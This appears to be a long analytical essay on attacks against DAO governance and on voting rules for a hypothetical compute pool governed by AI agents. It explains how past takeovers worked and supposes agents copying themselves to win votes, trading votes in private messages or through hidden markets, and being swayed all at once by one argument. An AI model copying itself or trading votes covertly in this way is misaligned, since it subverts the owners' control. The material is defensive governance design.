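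Suppose a token in the hypothetical DAO, which has ten million tokens and a threshold of 400,000 votes, costs $2, and the treasury holds $1 million in other currencies. Without opposition, an attacker pays $800,000 for the votes. If the tokens resell for 20 per cent less, the attacker loses $160,000 on them and gains $1 million from the treasury. If opponents cast 700,000 votes, the attacker needs $1.4 million of tokens but still loses only $280,000 on them. At the same discount, the attack stops being profitable only when winning takes 2.5 million tokens, which is a quarter of the supply and five times the average turnout in the survey.

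This calculation assumes a constant price, but a large purchase drives the price up. The two largest decentralised exchanges had enough tokens on offer to match the usual turnout for only two of the DAOs surveyed. This limited supply offers some protection, but the count left out centralised exchanges, where an attacker can also buy. Borrowing the tokens makes an attack cheaper. The borrower puts up collateral, pays a fee and returns the tokens after the vote, so the lender bears any fall in their price. A flash loan needs no collateral, and an attacker used one against the digital currency project Beanstalk in 2022.

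### BonkDAO

BonkDAO governs BONK, a token on the Solana blockchain, through Realms, a platform that more than 800 DAOs use. *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026), by the security firm QuillAudits, lists the settings in force last summer. One token carried one vote, and anyone with 100 million tokens could make a proposal. The quorum was 1 per cent of the supply, or 879.95 billion tokens. A passed proposal could transfer the treasury without a further signature or a timelock.

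On 30 June 2026 a wallet submitted proposal 76, "Sowellian BonkDAO", which promised to rebuild the organisation. According to Halborn, another security firm, it also promised to reward those who voted yes. Its list of actions, public from the first day, included a transfer of 4.426 trillion tokens to a wallet the proposer controlled. On 4 and 5 July a second wallet acquired about 882 billion tokens for around $4.4 million, buying some on exchanges and borrowing the rest.

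Voting closed at 09:42 UTC on 6 July, with 882.4 billion votes in favour and 0.7 billion against. The attacker passed the threshold by less than 0.3 per cent, evidently wanting to spend no more than necessary. QuillAudits gives the turnout as 2.9 per cent, but the votes it reports add up to only about 1 per cent of the supply on which the quorum was based. The transfer ran in the same transaction that closed the vote. Rekt's *BonkDAO*, a critical account by an anonymous author, puts the organisation's first public statement more than eight hours after the transfer.

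QuillAudits values the loss at $21.2 million, Rekt at $19.3 million, and Halborn and BonkDAO at about $20 million. All four describe the same transfer but price the token differently. The attacker could not have sold the tokens for any of these sums, because selling 5 per cent of all BONK would have pushed the price down. Most of the tokens went into a new wallet instead.

The price of BONK hardly matters for the test above. The treasury held 5 per cent of the supply and the threshold was 1 per cent, so the votes would have cost about a fifth of the funds they could control at any token price. Reselling the tokens reduced the cost further. Rekt reports that the voting wallet sold $5.3 million of its tokens within hours. That figure seems too high, since the wallet's entire stake was worth about $3.8 million at the price implied by Rekt's own estimate of the loss. Even if resale raised only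 $3.8 million, the attacker may have paid just $600,000 or so, net, for control of some $20 million.

QuillAudits concludes that a quorum protects a treasury only if it costs more to buy than the treasury is worth. This advice is too lenient because it ignores resale. If BonkDAO's quorum had been 6 per cent, the votes would have cost about $26 million, more than the treasury held. But if the attacker had again lost about 14 per cent on resale, the net cost would have been only $3.6 million. The difficulty of finding that many tokens at that price would have protected BonkDAO more than the percentage itself.

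### A percentage of what?

BonkDAO at least measured its quorum against every token in existence, but Term Finance, a lending service run by Term Labs, measured participation against a much smaller number.

Term's customers deposited money in vaults, each with its own DAO. To vote, depositors first had to exchange their vault shares for a separate voting token, and almost none did. *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, a report by Nexus Mutual, which provides cover against such losses, found that five earlier proposals had drawn no votes. In the vault that held ether, a digital currency, only one account could vote, and it had 0.05 shares. *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026) reports that anyone could make a proposal there, and that a proposal needed 50 per cent support and 5 per cent participation to pass. Participation was measured as a percentage of the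 voting tokens, so vault shares that had not been exchanged did not count.

On 17 August 2026 an attacker put half an ether into the vault and exchanged the resulting 0.485 shares for voting tokens. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) calculates that this was 90.66 per cent of the vote. Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, written a few hours after the theft, disputes that the attacker had a majority and gives the stake as 0.017 per cent. Both percentages are correct, but Sawinyh's is based on all the shares in the vault, while BlockSec's is based only on those that could vote, as the contract's was. The participation threshold was about 0.027 shares, worth about $66.

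The proposal was then public for six days. Depositors who noticed it could have withdrawn their money, but they probably could not have outvoted it. According to BlockSec, the contract took its snapshot of voting tokens when the proposal was made, so tokens acquired later did not count in that vote. On 23 August the proposal's first actions cancelled the seven-day delay meant to apply to such decisions, and the rest emptied the vault. A second wallet did much the same to five other vaults after depositing $5 in each. More than an hour after the money was gone, a depositor who held nearly all the shares in the ether vault exchanged them for votes.

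The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) reported that Term Labs confirmed the attack but gave no figure for the loss. The transfers that Sawinyh read from the blockchain come to about $8.46 million. Term Labs later cut the value of a share in the ether vault by 97 per cent, which is consistent with that total. The attacker's cost is less certain. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) repeats a figure of $951 from another news site. Half an ether was worth about $1,190 on the day of the theft, so $951 would be right only if ether had been a fifth cheaper six days earlier. On either figure, the attacker took at least $6,900 for each dollar spent.

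Another lending service, Moonwell, had a quorum of 40 million tokens on one of the blockchains where it operates. A fixed quorum does not shrink when voters lose interest, but the tokens needed to meet it can become cheaper. In March 2026 the tokens traded at fractions of a cent, and an attacker bought enough to reach the quorum for about $1,800. The proposal would have given the attacker control of seven lending markets and access to $1.08 million. *The $1,808 Governance Heist*, posted anonymously by ohmygod before the vote closed, plausibly argues that nobody had adjusted the quorum as the token lost its value.

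This time opponents voted, and DL News reported that 68 per cent of votes were against the proposal the day before voting closed. The attacker now had to outvote them as well as meet the quorum, and some observers feared that other wallets held votes in reserve. The attack seems to have failed, since The Block wrote in August only that it had "threatened" money. However, Web3 is Going Just Great's later *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year* still lists it among Moonwell's exploits.

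Neutron, a blockchain that had gone into maintenance mode in June, shows why V can exceed a DAO's own treasury. In September an attacker spent $20,200 on its governance tokens and won a vote that gave them control of two applications built on it. The applications' contracts held $9.5 million, according to White in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. The attacker took $1.8 million before operators halted the chain. A governance token's price depends largely on expectations for the project, and it can collapse while other people's money is still in the contracts.

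A vote can even give an attacker access to money held outside the DAO's contracts. In July an attacker used about $600 of tokens to take over BarnBridge, whose users had years earlier given its software permission to move their funds. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* reports that about 50 wallets lost some $777,000. Blockaid, which sells protection against these attacks, counted seven takeovers between early June and early August, with combined losses of about $22 million, nearly all of it from BonkDAO. The count includes only attacks that were carried out and noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how likely an attack on another DAO is.

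### Two narrow escapes at Indexed Finance

Indexed Finance, which managed portfolios of digital currencies, had lost most of its following by November 2023, but its timelock contract still held tokens. On 16 November an attacker spent ten hours buying governance tokens, submitted a proposal to take control of the contract, voted for it and then sold the governance tokens. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, one of the founders called for votes against the proposal, and it narrowly failed.

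A snapshot lets an attacker vote and then sell before the result can lower the price. In this case, the early sale also left the proposer with too few tokens to sustain a proposal. Under the DAO's rules, anyone could then have cancelled it, but nobody did.

Members feared a second attempt, so they made their own proposal to transfer the contract to an address that nobody controlled. If it had passed, everything inside would have been locked permanently. The next day, the 22nd, another attacker appeared with more tokens than the first, and the votes against fell short. But the members' proposal was due to run first, and the attacker had bought too late to vote on it. The two sides bargained through messages attached to blockchain transactions, and the attacker withdrew for about $10,000.

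The first attacker had bought too few tokens, and the second had arrived a day late. The members defended themselves by threatening to reduce V to zero, without changing the price of a majority. That threat works only if they would rather lose everything than let the attacker have it. The DAO later stopped using token votes for this purpose and handed the contract to a wallet controlled jointly by former contributors.

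### Voters that can copy themselves

In the GPU pool, an owner can gain votes without buying them, by copying its agents. Suppose the owners give each agent one vote. A has six of the twelve votes, one short of a majority. If it copies one of its agents, it has seven of thirteen. The previous section's rule makes a copy share its original's allowance of hours but doesn't cover votes, so A can then use its majority to repeal that rule as well.

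This fails the cost-of-control test badly. B and C together receive 500 hours a day, worth $1,000 at an invented price of $2 an hour. A majority can reassign those hours, and the copy that gives A its majority costs almost nothing to run. B could start a copy of its own, which would leave A with seven votes of fourteen, one short of a majority, but then A would start another. Reid and colleagues' definition, which counts every running instance as an agent, makes sense for assessing risks but would be a very bad voting qualification.

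One remedy is a refundable deposit for each registered agent. If the deposit is $10,000 and the interest rate is 5 per cent, locking up the money costs A $1.37 a day, against the $1,000 a day it stands to gain. For lost interest alone to deter A, the deposit would have to be $7.3 million per agent, which C could hardly afford for its own two agents. As with tokens, only the money an attacker doesn't get back acts as a deterrent. A much smaller deposit would do if A forfeited it for registering a copy, but somebody would have to prove that the thirteenth agent was a copy, and A could disguise it with a new name, different instructions and a small job.

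The owners can avoid that argument by giving votes to principals instead of agents. If A, B and C have one vote each, starting more copies of an agent gains no votes. But a company can still gain votes by creating subsidiaries. If A moves some of its agents to two new subsidiaries, the pool has five principals and A controls three of them. Setting up a company takes longer than starting a program and leaves records, but it can still cost less than one day's gain from controlling the pool. The rule therefore has to treat companies under common control as one principal and require each principal to disclose who controls it.

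Equal votes may not satisfy A, which runs half the agents. The owners could fix the weights at six, four and two, even if the number of agents later changes, but voting power isn't proportional to weight. A motion needs seven votes to pass. A can reach seven with either B or C, while B and C together have only six, so nothing passes without A, and B's four votes give it no more power than C's two. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how often a voter's withdrawal would turn a winning coalition into a losing one. Here it gives A 60 per cent of the power and the other two 20 per cent each. With weights of five, four and three, any two owners could pass a motion, and all three would have equal power.

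Whichever voting system the owners choose, they need a register of voters. The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo recommends standard identifiers and registries, and cryptography can partly meet this need. Each voter signs its votes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. Signatures can prove that two votes came from the same key, but not that two keys belong to different owners, because keys, like blockchain addresses, are free to create. Somebody has to check who owns each key before it goes on the register, and that person can decide elections by delaying checks or favoring some owners.

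Keys also work differently for agents than for people. If someone copies an agent and its key, the two copies can sign contradictory ballots, so the rules must specify which ballot counts. If a developer replaces the model behind an agent, the key still works, although the agent may now vote differently. If votes belong to principals, an agent also needs a written mandate from its principal, because a signed ballot doesn't show whether anybody authorised the agent to vote. The mandate must specify what the agent may vote on, until when, and how the principal can revoke it.

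The register also determines the quorum, which raises the problem that Term Labs had. If only agents that have opted in to voting count towards the total, a few active ones can govern a large, inattentive collective. If every agent ever registered counts, the quorum can become impossible to meet. For example, if seven of twelve registered agents have been shut down, only five can vote, and a quorum of seven can never be met. Entries therefore need an expiry date, and the quorum should be a fraction of all agents currently entitled to vote, whether or not they have ever voted.

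Some collectives will be open to the public and have too many owners to investigate individually. They could use a personhood check, such as an identity document or iris scan, to establish that each owner is a human being who hasn't already enrolled. This makes it harder to invent owners. But a company with 200 employees can ask all of them to enrol, and people can lend or sell their credentials, which brings back vote buying. The check also requires people to hand over sensitive data, and somebody has to decide how to treat organisations, which aren't persons in this sense. It would add little for three companies that know one another.

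The pool's owners choose one vote per principal, with companies under common control counting as one. Two votes pass a proposal, and only principals on the register when it is made may vote on it. A new principal can join only if all the existing ones agree. These rules still let any two owners take the third's hours, so the owners add a clause that no vote may reduce an owner's share without that owner's consent. That clause lowers V, as the members of Indexed Finance tried to do, but without destroying anything. It also lets C block a sensible reform indefinitely.

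### Voters that share a model

Counting votes per principal stops A from gaining votes by running more agents, but B and C may well run their agents on the same model. Whether those agents should count as independent voters depends on what the vote is for.

Some votes decide whose interests prevail, such as a vote on whether idle hours should go to the highest bidder. B and C have separate interests even if their agents use the same model, just as two people who read the same newspaper do. Taking away one of their votes because they bought from the same supplier would be unfair, and it would give A a reason to buy from a different one.

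Other votes are meant to settle a question of fact, such as whether a set of bookings was designed to shut others out. Shared mistakes make these votes less reliable. If eleven voters are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 92 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as any one voter.

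Most groups of agents will fall between these extremes, and the owners can measure where. Suppose they test two models on 200 old cases with known answers, and each gets 40 wrong. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about eight of the same cases. If both are wrong on 24, the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The average of n votes with correlation ρ between every pair is only as reliable as the average of

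n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.5, twelve votes are worth 1.8. Adding more voters of the same kind can never take the figure past two.

Using models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Sharing a developer or an architecture made errors more alike, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Today's models are well ahead of those in the study, but they may be no more independent if accuracy and similarity rise together. The study also used benchmark questions and a résumé-screening task, so it doesn't show how agents would err when judging each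 other's conduct.

Correlated votes can also make a pool easier to attack. To control a majority of twelve independent agents, an attacker has to persuade or pay at least seven of them. If all twelve run on one model, a single misleading argument may persuade them all, and the attacker can test versions of it in private on another copy of that model. C in the cost-of-control test is then the cost of finding one argument that works. A developer's update could also shift all twelve votes overnight without anyone intending an attack.

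A specification can cap how many votes on questions of fact may come from one model or one developer. To enforce the cap, the register must record which model each agent runs on, and owners must report this honestly or let somebody inspect their systems. The specification must also define when a modified model counts as a different one, since A could retrain a model slightly and register it under a new name. For the pool, it is simpler not to have the twelve agents decide questions of fact. A panel of three models from different developers, tested on old cases for shared errors, would be a better way to decide them than a vote among agents whose owners all have something to gain.

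## Proposals, ballots and counting rules

The GPU pool's register lists who may vote, but the owners still need a procedure for turning an idea into a decision. It must specify who may make a proposal, what the voters see, when the system measures their voting power and when voting ends. It must also specify what a ballot looks like, how to count the ballots and how to break a tie. Any of these choices can change the outcome, even if the voters' preferences stay the same.

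### Getting a proposal to a vote

A minimum token holding for proposers keeps out spam but does little to stop an attacker, since anyone who can buy enough votes to win can usually meet the minimum too. Whale Alert's *YAM Finance faces governance takeover attempt* (2026) describes an attacker who delegated about 504,000 tokens to their own account, enough both to submit a proposal and to reach the quorum. The proposal could have given the attacker control of the DAO's timelock, with about $337,000 at risk.

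Among agents, spam is the bigger worry. An agent can write hundreds of proposals in the time a person takes to read one, and a harmful proposal is easy to miss among many dull ones. A cap on open proposals deals with this better than a token threshold. In the pool, each owner may have one proposal open at a time. Agents may draft it, but the owner has to sign it. The proposal needs no second sponsor because it can't pass without a second owner's vote.

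The proposal must also contain everything that will run if it passes. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2022 flash-loan attack on Beanstalk got around this. The attacker's proposal pointed to an address with no contract yet, so members had nothing to read during the required 24-hour wait. The attacker then borrowed $1 billion, enough for about 80 per cent of the voting power. A single transaction put the contract in place, passed the proposal and moved $182 million. To prevent this, a proposal in the pool must include the complete new manifest and its SHA-256 fingerprint, and the controller installs only a file that matches the fingerprint.

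A specification should also cover what happens after a proposal fails. In October 2026, Abracadabra, a DAO behind a digital currency that had lost its fixed value long before, voted on whether to shut down. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the proposal passed on its second attempt, after the DAO had cut the quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000. A failing project may need a lower quorum to close at all, but if the rules allow a lower quorum and an immediate second vote, the original quorum offers no protection. The pool's owners therefore require a 30-day wait before a second vote on a failed proposal, unless all three agree to vote sooner.

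### When voting power counts and when voting ends

The Beanstalk attack worked because people could vote with tokens as soon as they acquired them. Counting votes from a snapshot taken before the loan would have excluded the borrowed tokens. If the contract takes the snapshot when a member submits a proposal, nobody can buy votes in response to the proposal, as BonkDAO's attacker did. But members who haven't yet activated their votes can't vote on it either, like the depositors at Term Finance. OpenZeppelin's example leaves a one-day gap before the snapshot, which lets members activate their votes but also lets an attacker buy tokens.

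Wango and colleagues propose to use many snapshots instead of one. An account's voting power would be

w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + wₘtₘ

where t₁ is the number of tokens the account held at the first snapshot, w₁ is the weight of that snapshot, and so on. With 30 daily snapshots of equal weight, 600,000 tokens bought just before the last snapshot count as only 20,000 votes. A flash loan counts for nothing, because the borrower repays it before any snapshot can record it.

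The proposal leaves the weights to the community or to a central third party, so whoever sets them can favour early holders over newcomers. The formula also counts only past holdings. Someone who held 600,000 tokens for 29 days and then sold them all would still have 580,000 votes, with no tokens at stake. Capping each account's votes at its current balance would fix that.

Their example of a counting rule has another gap. It approves a proposal if

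votes for ≥ votes against × s / (1 − s)

where s is the required share of the votes. If s is one half, a tie passes. So does a proposal on which nobody votes, because zero is at least zero. A human returning officer would laugh at that result, but a smart contract would carry it out.

Curve, a currency exchange, instead weights votes by how many tokens a holder has locked up and how much time is left on the lock, which can last up to four years. Voting power therefore shrinks as the end of the lock approaches. Locking exposes voters to the consequences of their decisions, and Wango and colleagues know of no successful flash-loan attack on Curve's governance. The drawback is that people who can afford to tie up their money for years gain influence over those who can't.

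Attackers can also cast a large vote in the last few minutes, when opponents have no time to respond. Hifi Finance may have lost control of its DAO this way in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* relays the account of a single blockchain researcher, Spreek, who linked a last-minute ballot to four transfers funded through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from. By this account, the attacker won control, created 25 million governance tokens and then moved about $1 million of users' collateral.

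A common remedy is to extend voting if a late vote changes the result or meets the quorum. The pool doesn't need this because its owners can't acquire extra votes, and the third owner can't outvote the other two however much time it has. Voting closes after three days, or as soon as all three owners have voted.

### One set of ballots, three winners

A yes-or-no vote works only once the owners have settled on a plan. Suppose they have three plans to stop wasting idle hours: sell the hours to the highest bidder (X), give them out by lottery (Y), or give them to whichever job has waited longest (Z). Before voting, the owners ask their twelve agents for advice. Five agents rank the plans X, Z, Y; four rank them Y, Z, X; and three rank them Z, Y, X.

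| Counting rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: first choices | 5 | 4 | 3 | X |
| Instant runoff: votes in the final round | 5 | 7 | eliminated | Y |
| Borda: two points for a first place, one for a second | 10 | 11 | 15 | Z |
| Copeland: head-to-head wins | 0 | 1 | 2 | Z |

Plurality picks X, although seven of the twelve agents like it least. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first choices, and transfers its three votes to Y, which then beats X seven to five. Copeland's rule compares the plans in pairs. Z wins because it beats X seven to five and Y eight to four, and X comes last because it loses to both. The phrase "the plan with the most support" could describe any of these three winners.

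Copeland's rule suits the pool because it uses the whole ranking and finds a compromise if one exists. But it doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose the four agents that favour Y falsely rank X above Z. X now beats Z nine to three, Z still beats Y eight to four, and Y still beats X seven to five, so the three plans tie with one win each. Such a cycle can also occur when everyone votes honestly, even with only three voters.

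So the specification needs a tie-break, and the owners must choose it before they see any ballots. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) award half a point for a drawn comparison, which twelve voters can easily produce, and settle equal totals by a fixed order of the options. The four agents' lie wins them their favourite plan if Y comes first in that order, but gets them X, their least favourite, if the order is alphabetical.

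A fixed order also gives some plans an advantage that has nothing to do with the votes. The owners instead choose the plan with the fewest votes against it in its worst defeat, a rule called minimax. Seven agents voted against X in its only defeat, eight against Y and nine against Z, so X wins and the lie backfires. If plans also tie under minimax, the existing rule stays in force.

Whatever the tie-break, any deterministic rule with at least three possible winners sometimes lets a voter gain by casting a false ballot, unless the rule lets a single voter decide (the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem). Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built 600 small elections to test whether language models can find such ballots. In the half where one voter could gain by lying, a ballot picked at random succeeded 22 per cent of the time. They haven't yet reported how models do. The voter in their test sees everyone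 else's ballots, and without that information it is much harder to know which false ballot would help.

### What happens when language models vote

The counting rule has mattered less in experiments than in the pool's example. In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) first surveyed 52 systems in which language-model agents work together. In 23 of them, one agent or a small group decided for everybody. Another 13 used plurality or a stricter version of it, such as unanimity, and almost all the rest had no collective decision or didn't specify one.

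They then built GEDI, a module that counts ranked ballots under different rules, and tested it on multiple-choice exams. Ten agents running on the same model each ranked the possible answers independently. With GPT-4, plurality got 82.5 per cent of the questions right on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Borda, instant runoff, minimax and the similar ranked pairs method all got 81.9 per cent. One agent's ballot, picked at random, got 75.6 per cent. Most rules needed only three voters to improve on a single agent, and they stayed accurate until about four of the ten agents were voting at random.

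These models are now far out of date, but the reason the rules agreed probably still applies. Copies of one model tend to have the same favourite, and nearly every rule will pick an option that most voters rank first. Agents that compete for scarce hours on behalf of different owners are more likely to split. The exam questions also had right answers, unlike the question of how to share idle hours.

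Ruan and Zhang (2026) cite the study in *AgentCity* to support their own design for governing agents, but they credit it to "Deshpande & Jin" and wrongly report that it found Copeland's and Schulze's rules more accurate and robust than plurality. Zhao and colleagues tested neither rule. They did test minimax and ranked pairs, which, like Copeland's rule, always elect an option that beats every other head to head if there is one. Both scored about the same as plurality, which also withstood random voters surprisingly well. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect more accurate decisions from Copeland's rule, and the case for using it in the pool rests on how it treats divided opinions.

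Malformed ballots were also a problem in GEDI, which counted a vote only if all ten agents returned a complete ranking in the right format. Ten agents running Llama 3 8B, a small model, did this on 1,946 of 5,700 questions, and ten running GPT-4 did it on 5,572. If mistakes were independent, about nine in ten of the individual Llama ballots were valid. Today's models rarely get a short ranking wrong, but discarding the whole vote over one bad ballot lets any agent veto a decision by submitting an invalid one. In the pool, an agent gets one chance to correct an invalid ballot. If the correction is also invalid, the count goes ahead without that ballot.

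Approval voting, in which a voter may support as many options as it likes, can leave a group without a decision. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), groups of three Llama 3 agents discussed a question and then chose an answer. Under approval voting, 59 per cent of the groups reached no decision, often because the agents approved every answer. Other ballots avoid this by forcing a choice. A specification that uses approval voting could cap the number of approvals, though newer models may not approve answers as readily as these did.

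Discussion before the vote didn't help much either. When Kaesberg and colleagues raised the number of discussion rounds from one to ten, accuracy on a reasoning test declined slightly, apart from an unexplained jump at the tenth round. But having each agent draft an answer before it saw anyone else's improved results by up to 3.3 per cent.

Larger models may benefit more from discussion. *L-MAD* (2026) compared voting with negotiated consensus on legal reasoning. With models of about 8 billion parameters, voting did better, because agents under pressure to agree often adopted the first or dominant argument even if it was wrong. With models above 30 billion, consensus generally did better, and the discussion worked more like peer review. The better method also depends on the task. In the experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, voting scored 55 per cent on murder mysteries, against 28 for consensus,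 but on a hard knowledge test consensus scored 36 per cent, against 31 for voting.

The pool's owners can find out which applies to their own agents by collecting one ballot before the discussion and another after it. They count only the second, but comparing the two shows how often discussion changes a ballot and, on old cases with known answers, whether the changes are for the better.

### What voters see while they vote

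Even the order of the options can change how agents vote. *FlockVote* (2025) used language models to simulate American voters and swapped the two candidates' places in the form that the agents filled in. This change alone made the simulated swing voters switch sides, presumably because they were close to indifferent between the candidates.

Other models show little sign of this. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents to pick four songs from a list of 48. Most of the 13 models chose about equally often from every position, while two small ones slightly preferred the top of the list. Since order effects vary so much between models, the safest course is to vary the order. Three plans can appear in six orders, so the pool can give each order to two of its twelve agents.

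A running tally influences agents more. In the same experiment, each agent read the lyrics of the four songs it had picked and decided which to recommend. Some groups of agents saw how many recommendations each song already had, and others didn't. In all 13 models, seeing the counts shifted recommendations away from what agents chose without them, and separate groups using the same model produced different hits. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later agents' choices better than the songs' own appeal did, again in every model.

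People also follow the crowd, but in an earlier experiment with human listeners, later choices moved closer to what people liked independently in 15 of 16 groups. The language models' choices did not reliably correct in this way. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 was about as susceptible as people when the list was sorted. The comparison is rough because the humans chose real songs under somewhat different conditions. Recommending songs also differs from voting on a rule, but hiding the tally has little downside.

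Votes on a blockchain are normally visible as they come in. To hide them, each agent can first publish only a fingerprint of its ballot, then reveal the ballot after voting closes. But three plans allow only six rankings, so anyone could compute all six fingerprints and match them to the published ones to read the ballots. Each agent therefore has to add a long random number to its ballot before computing the fingerprint. An agent that sees it is losing might also refuse to reveal its ballot. In the pool, that ballot doesn't count, and the log records the refusal.

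### Votes for sale

Once everyone has revealed their ballots, a vote buyer can check that each seller voted as agreed. Some votes are sold openly. Paladin, a blockchain lending service, let holders deposit their governance tokens and let borrowers pay a fee for the voting power alone.

Time-weighted voting makes renting votes more expensive, but not by enough to deter an attacker. In the previous section's hypothetical DAO, 400,000 tokens at $2 each could win control of a $1 million treasury. Renting those tokens for one day would cost $219 at an assumed rate of 10 per cent a year. If voting power depended on the average balance over 30 days, and borrowed tokens counted towards the borrower's balance, the rent would be about $6,600.

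Voters can also sell their votes in secret. In 2018 Philip Daian and colleagues described a hidden market for votes, which they called a Dark DAO. It relies on trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that can prove which program it is running without letting even the machine's owner look inside. A seller gives control of its voting key to a program in this hardware, and the program casts the votes the buyer has paid for. These look like ordinary votes, so outsiders cannot tell how many have been sold.

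Agents could use such a market more easily than people can. An owner could run an entire agent inside trusted hardware and prove to a buyer how it will vote. Agents may not need the hardware, because two of them can swap a vote for GPU-hours in a private message. Preventing agents from communicating isn't a dependable safeguard, since OpenAI's agents built their own message board.

The best-known defence against vote buying is to prevent sellers from proving how they voted. MACI, a voting system that Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2019, has voters encrypt their ballots and lets them secretly replace their keys. A seller can still show a buyer a ballot, but the buyer can't tell whether the seller has already cancelled it. A coordinator counts the votes and publishes a mathematical proof that the count is correct. But the coordinator can read every ballot and could help a buyer.

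MACI doesn't stop a Dark DAO that has controlled the seller's key from the start, because the seller then can't secretly replace it. It also doesn't stop a buyer who promises to pay everyone if the proposal passes, since that buyer doesn't need to know who voted for it. Looking for suspicious voting patterns is unreliable too, because agents running on the same model may vote alike without any deal.

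Secret ballots would achieve little among the pool's three owners, because the loser of a two-to-one vote knows how both of the others voted. The owners therefore vote openly and treat deals among themselves as ordinary bargaining. The clause that protects each owner's share limits how much an owner can lose to a bought vote. The agents' ranking is only advice, so the owners can still reject it even if somebody buys seven of the agents' twelve votes.

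## Carrying out what was decided

After two of the pool's owners vote for a new manifest, the scheduler keeps running the old one until something installs the replacement. The installed file may differ from the one the owners approved, or it may be the approved file but contain a bad rule that takes effect before anyone who would object has seen it. An execution procedure therefore has to ensure that the installed manifest is the approved one, and leave time for someone to stop it before it takes effect.

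### A week at Compound

The Governor contracts of Compound and OpenZeppelin have a widely copied procedure for both. On 28 January 2025, ScopeLift, a governance software developer, proposed replacing Compound's voting contracts with a version built on OpenZeppelin's. In *Compound Governor Contracts Upgrade* (2025), it asked members to submit no other proposals until the change had been executed, around 4 February. The table shows the proposal's timetable, with the two middle dates calculated from the 28 January start using the settings in Compound's documentation.

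| Step | Setting | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | proposer needs 25,000 votes | 28 January |
| Voting weights recorded, voting opens | after 2 days of review | 30 January |
| Voting closes | after 3 days | 2 February |
| Earliest execution | after 2 days in the timelock | 4 February |

The final waiting period starts only when someone calls the function that queues the proposal. Anyone can call it, and anyone can execute the proposal afterwards, so no official can block a decision by ignoring it.

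The review period was added later than the rest. Until April 2021, voting opened one block after submission, a matter of seconds. Compound's *Governance Analysis Period* (2021) extended the wait to two days so that developers could check new code for errors and holders could move their votes. The contract stored the two days as 13,140 blocks, which assumes a new block about every 13 seconds. Feichtinger and colleagues found the same setting in March 2024, but OpenZeppelin's guide now assumes 12 seconds per block. At that pace the review lasts just under 44 hours, although nobody voted to shorten it. OpenZeppelin has since added an option to measure time in seconds, and the pool's manifest gives every delay in hours by the scheduler's clock.

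Timelocks also usually last two days. Of the 18 DAOs for which Feichtinger and colleagues list a delay, 12 used two days and the others ranged from zero to a week.

How people can use those days depends on who may cancel a proposal. At Compound, the proposer could cancel at any time before execution, and so could anyone else if the proposer's voting power fell below 25,000. Neither rule helps against an attacker who keeps the tokens. OpenZeppelin's *Governance*, the library's reference manual, describes a voting contract that lets a proposer cancel only before voting starts, and a timelock with a separate canceller role. The manual warns that giving this role to anyone besides the voting contract is very risky, since the holder could block whatever the voters approve. The warning is fair, but without a canceller, members who spot a malicious proposal in the queue can only take their money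 and leave. ScopeLift's version kept a "proposal guardian" for cancellations and let the members choose the guardian.

The delay also has to cover changes to itself. In OpenZeppelin's timelock, an instruction to shorten the delay takes effect only after the old delay has passed. Term Finance's vaults had no such protection, and the attacker's proposal cancelled their seven-day delay as its first step. OpenZeppelin's design is also vulnerable during setup, when the developers may use an administrator account that is exempt from the delay. They are supposed to give up that account once the roles are set.

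### Beanstalk's emergency clause

Beanstalk, the victim of the 2022 flash-loan attack, had two ways of executing a proposal. On the ordinary path, voting closed before the proposal ran, so money deposited after the close carried no weight. On the emergency path, a proposal could run while voting was still open if it was at least a day old and had two thirds of the votes. The attacker used the emergency path, according to gmhacker.eth's *Hack Analysis*, an article for the bug-bounty company Immunefi.

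The attacker submitted two proposals on 16 April 2022, one to send $250,000 to Ukraine's official donation address and the other to hand over Beanstalk's funds. A day later the attacker deposited the borrowed $1 billion and called the emergency function. The function counted the deposits at that instant and, because more than two thirds were in favour, ran the proposal.

Feichtinger and colleagues count about $76 million of the $182 million in damage as the attacker's profit. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, reports the theft of about $77 million in assets other than Beanstalk's own currency. According to gmhacker.eth, the team destroyed the rest.

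The one-day wait was not an effective safeguard because it came before the deciding votes. According to gmhacker.eth, the missing rule was a delay between voting and execution. Stephens, who heads the security firm Veridise, says in *Flash loan governance vulnerability* that it was a snapshot of voting power. Beanstalk's team agreed with Stephens, and The Paypers quotes its admission that the vote count was not "flash loan resistant".

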